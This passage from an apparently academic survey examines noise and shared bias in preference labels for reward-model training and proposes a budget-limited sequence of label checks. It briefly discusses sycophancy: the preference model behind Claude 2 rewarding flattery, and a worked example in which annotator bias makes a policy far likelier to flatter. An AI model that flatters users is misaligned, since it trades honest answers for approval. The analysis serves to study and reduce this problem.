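This mismatch has been argued for but not tested directly. There is good evidence for the separate pieces of the argument, including the sycophantic preference model behind Claude 2. *DeDPO* (2026), a study of image-generating models, compares an AI judge's labels with human ones and finds that the differences follow patterns instead of looking random. But it examines where the judge and people differ, not the biases they share. A direct test would plant the same bias in the judge and the human labels, clean the data with the judge, and measure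 the trained model on labels from people without the bias.

### Could one noise model cover every kind?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that sorting errors into kinds is unnecessary because researchers already have the right tools. A reward model can include terms for each annotator and each item, and a rich enough model could in principle represent any pattern of errors.

This is partly right, since CleanRM and BA-DPO are both richer models and both did better than simpler ones. But each needed information that ordinary labels don't supply. Pan and colleagues used trusted labels because the flip probabilities generally can't be worked out from noisy labels alone. Ferrara and colleagues needed the developer to name the feature, and even then their theorem leaves one choice open.

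Their model gives annotator $k$ these log-odds of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)+\theta_k\,\big[f(x,y_1)-f(x,y_2)\big]$$

Here $f$ is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is the annotator's bias towards the feature. The predictions stay the same if we add any number $c$ to the score of every response with the feature and subtract $c$ from every annotator's bias.

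Suppose two responses differ only in flattery. One annotator's log-odds of choosing the flattering response are 1.2, and another's are 0.4. Flattery might add nothing to quality, in which case their biases are 1.2 and 0.4, or it might add 0.8, in which case their biases are 0.4 and −0.4. Both accounts fit the labels equally well, however many are collected. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the policy's odds of flattering are about 3,000 times as high under the second account as under the first.

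Although the labels show that one annotator likes flattery more than the other, they can't show how much flattery a good answer should contain, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative decision.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the kinds also call for different actions. The developer should exclude an answer from someone with no opinion, ask a better question when the wording shaped the answer, repair the task when people misread it, and keep both answers when people want different things. A noise model could give all four kinds of answer the same low weight, and the developer would still not know which action to take.

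Their other argument, that standard noise models handle inconsistency poorly when it is biased in one direction, is weaker. BA-DPO shows that a noise model can include a direction once the developer knows which feature to look for.

### An order of steps for a limited budget

None of these studies tested a whole sequence of defences. The order below starts with steps that take little time or money and leaves corrections until there is evidence about the kind of error.

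1. Decide what makes a label correct. Write down which questions have one right answer and which ones users may answer differently, such as how long a reply should be.
2. Shuffle the sides and the queue, offer a tie option, and store the records that a later diagnosis will need. This costs little during collection, and nobody can reconstruct the records afterwards.
3. Show annotators about 5% of their items again in a later session, and give a few hundred pairs to several people. If people contradict themselves, suspect slips, unclear questions or unsettled views. If they contradict only each other, suspect different tastes or different readings of the instructions.
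4. Have people with search engines and other tools check about 550 random pairs. Add ten or more pairs from any topic that an outsider would profit from changing.
5. Match the remedy to what turns up. Collect more labels for random slips, penalise a feature that biases everyone, and remove an account that clicks at random. Keep the labels on both sides of a difference in taste.
6. Clean the rest by removing pairs that most of several different judges reject. Try the judges on the trusted pairs first, and flip labels only if most of their flags turn out to be right.
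7. Train one small model on the cleaned data and one on the original, then compare them on trusted labels that played no part in the cleaning. Look at groups of users separately where they want different things.

Any money for extra checks may be best spent on hard comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, raising the share of random labels from 25% to 50% lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on safety pairs, 4 on hard chat pairs and 10 on reasoning. However, the reasoning score recovered at 75% random labels, so these differences are only a rough guide.

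AI labels don't remove the need for trusted human labels. Frankel and colleagues prove that when a method fully corrects an AI judge's bias, noise in the human labels usually limits how accurate the method can be, no matter how many AI labels it uses.

Checks and ordinary labels come out of the same budget. Suppose a team can afford 10,000 labels, of which 20% would be wrong at random. If it spends 5% of the budget on repeats and buys 550 checks at four times the normal price, it can still afford 7,300 ordinary labels. By the rule for random flips, the checks are worth the money if they help the team bring the error rate below about 15%. The case for checking is stronger when the errors come from a shared bias, because the 2,700 labels the team gave up would have had the same bias.
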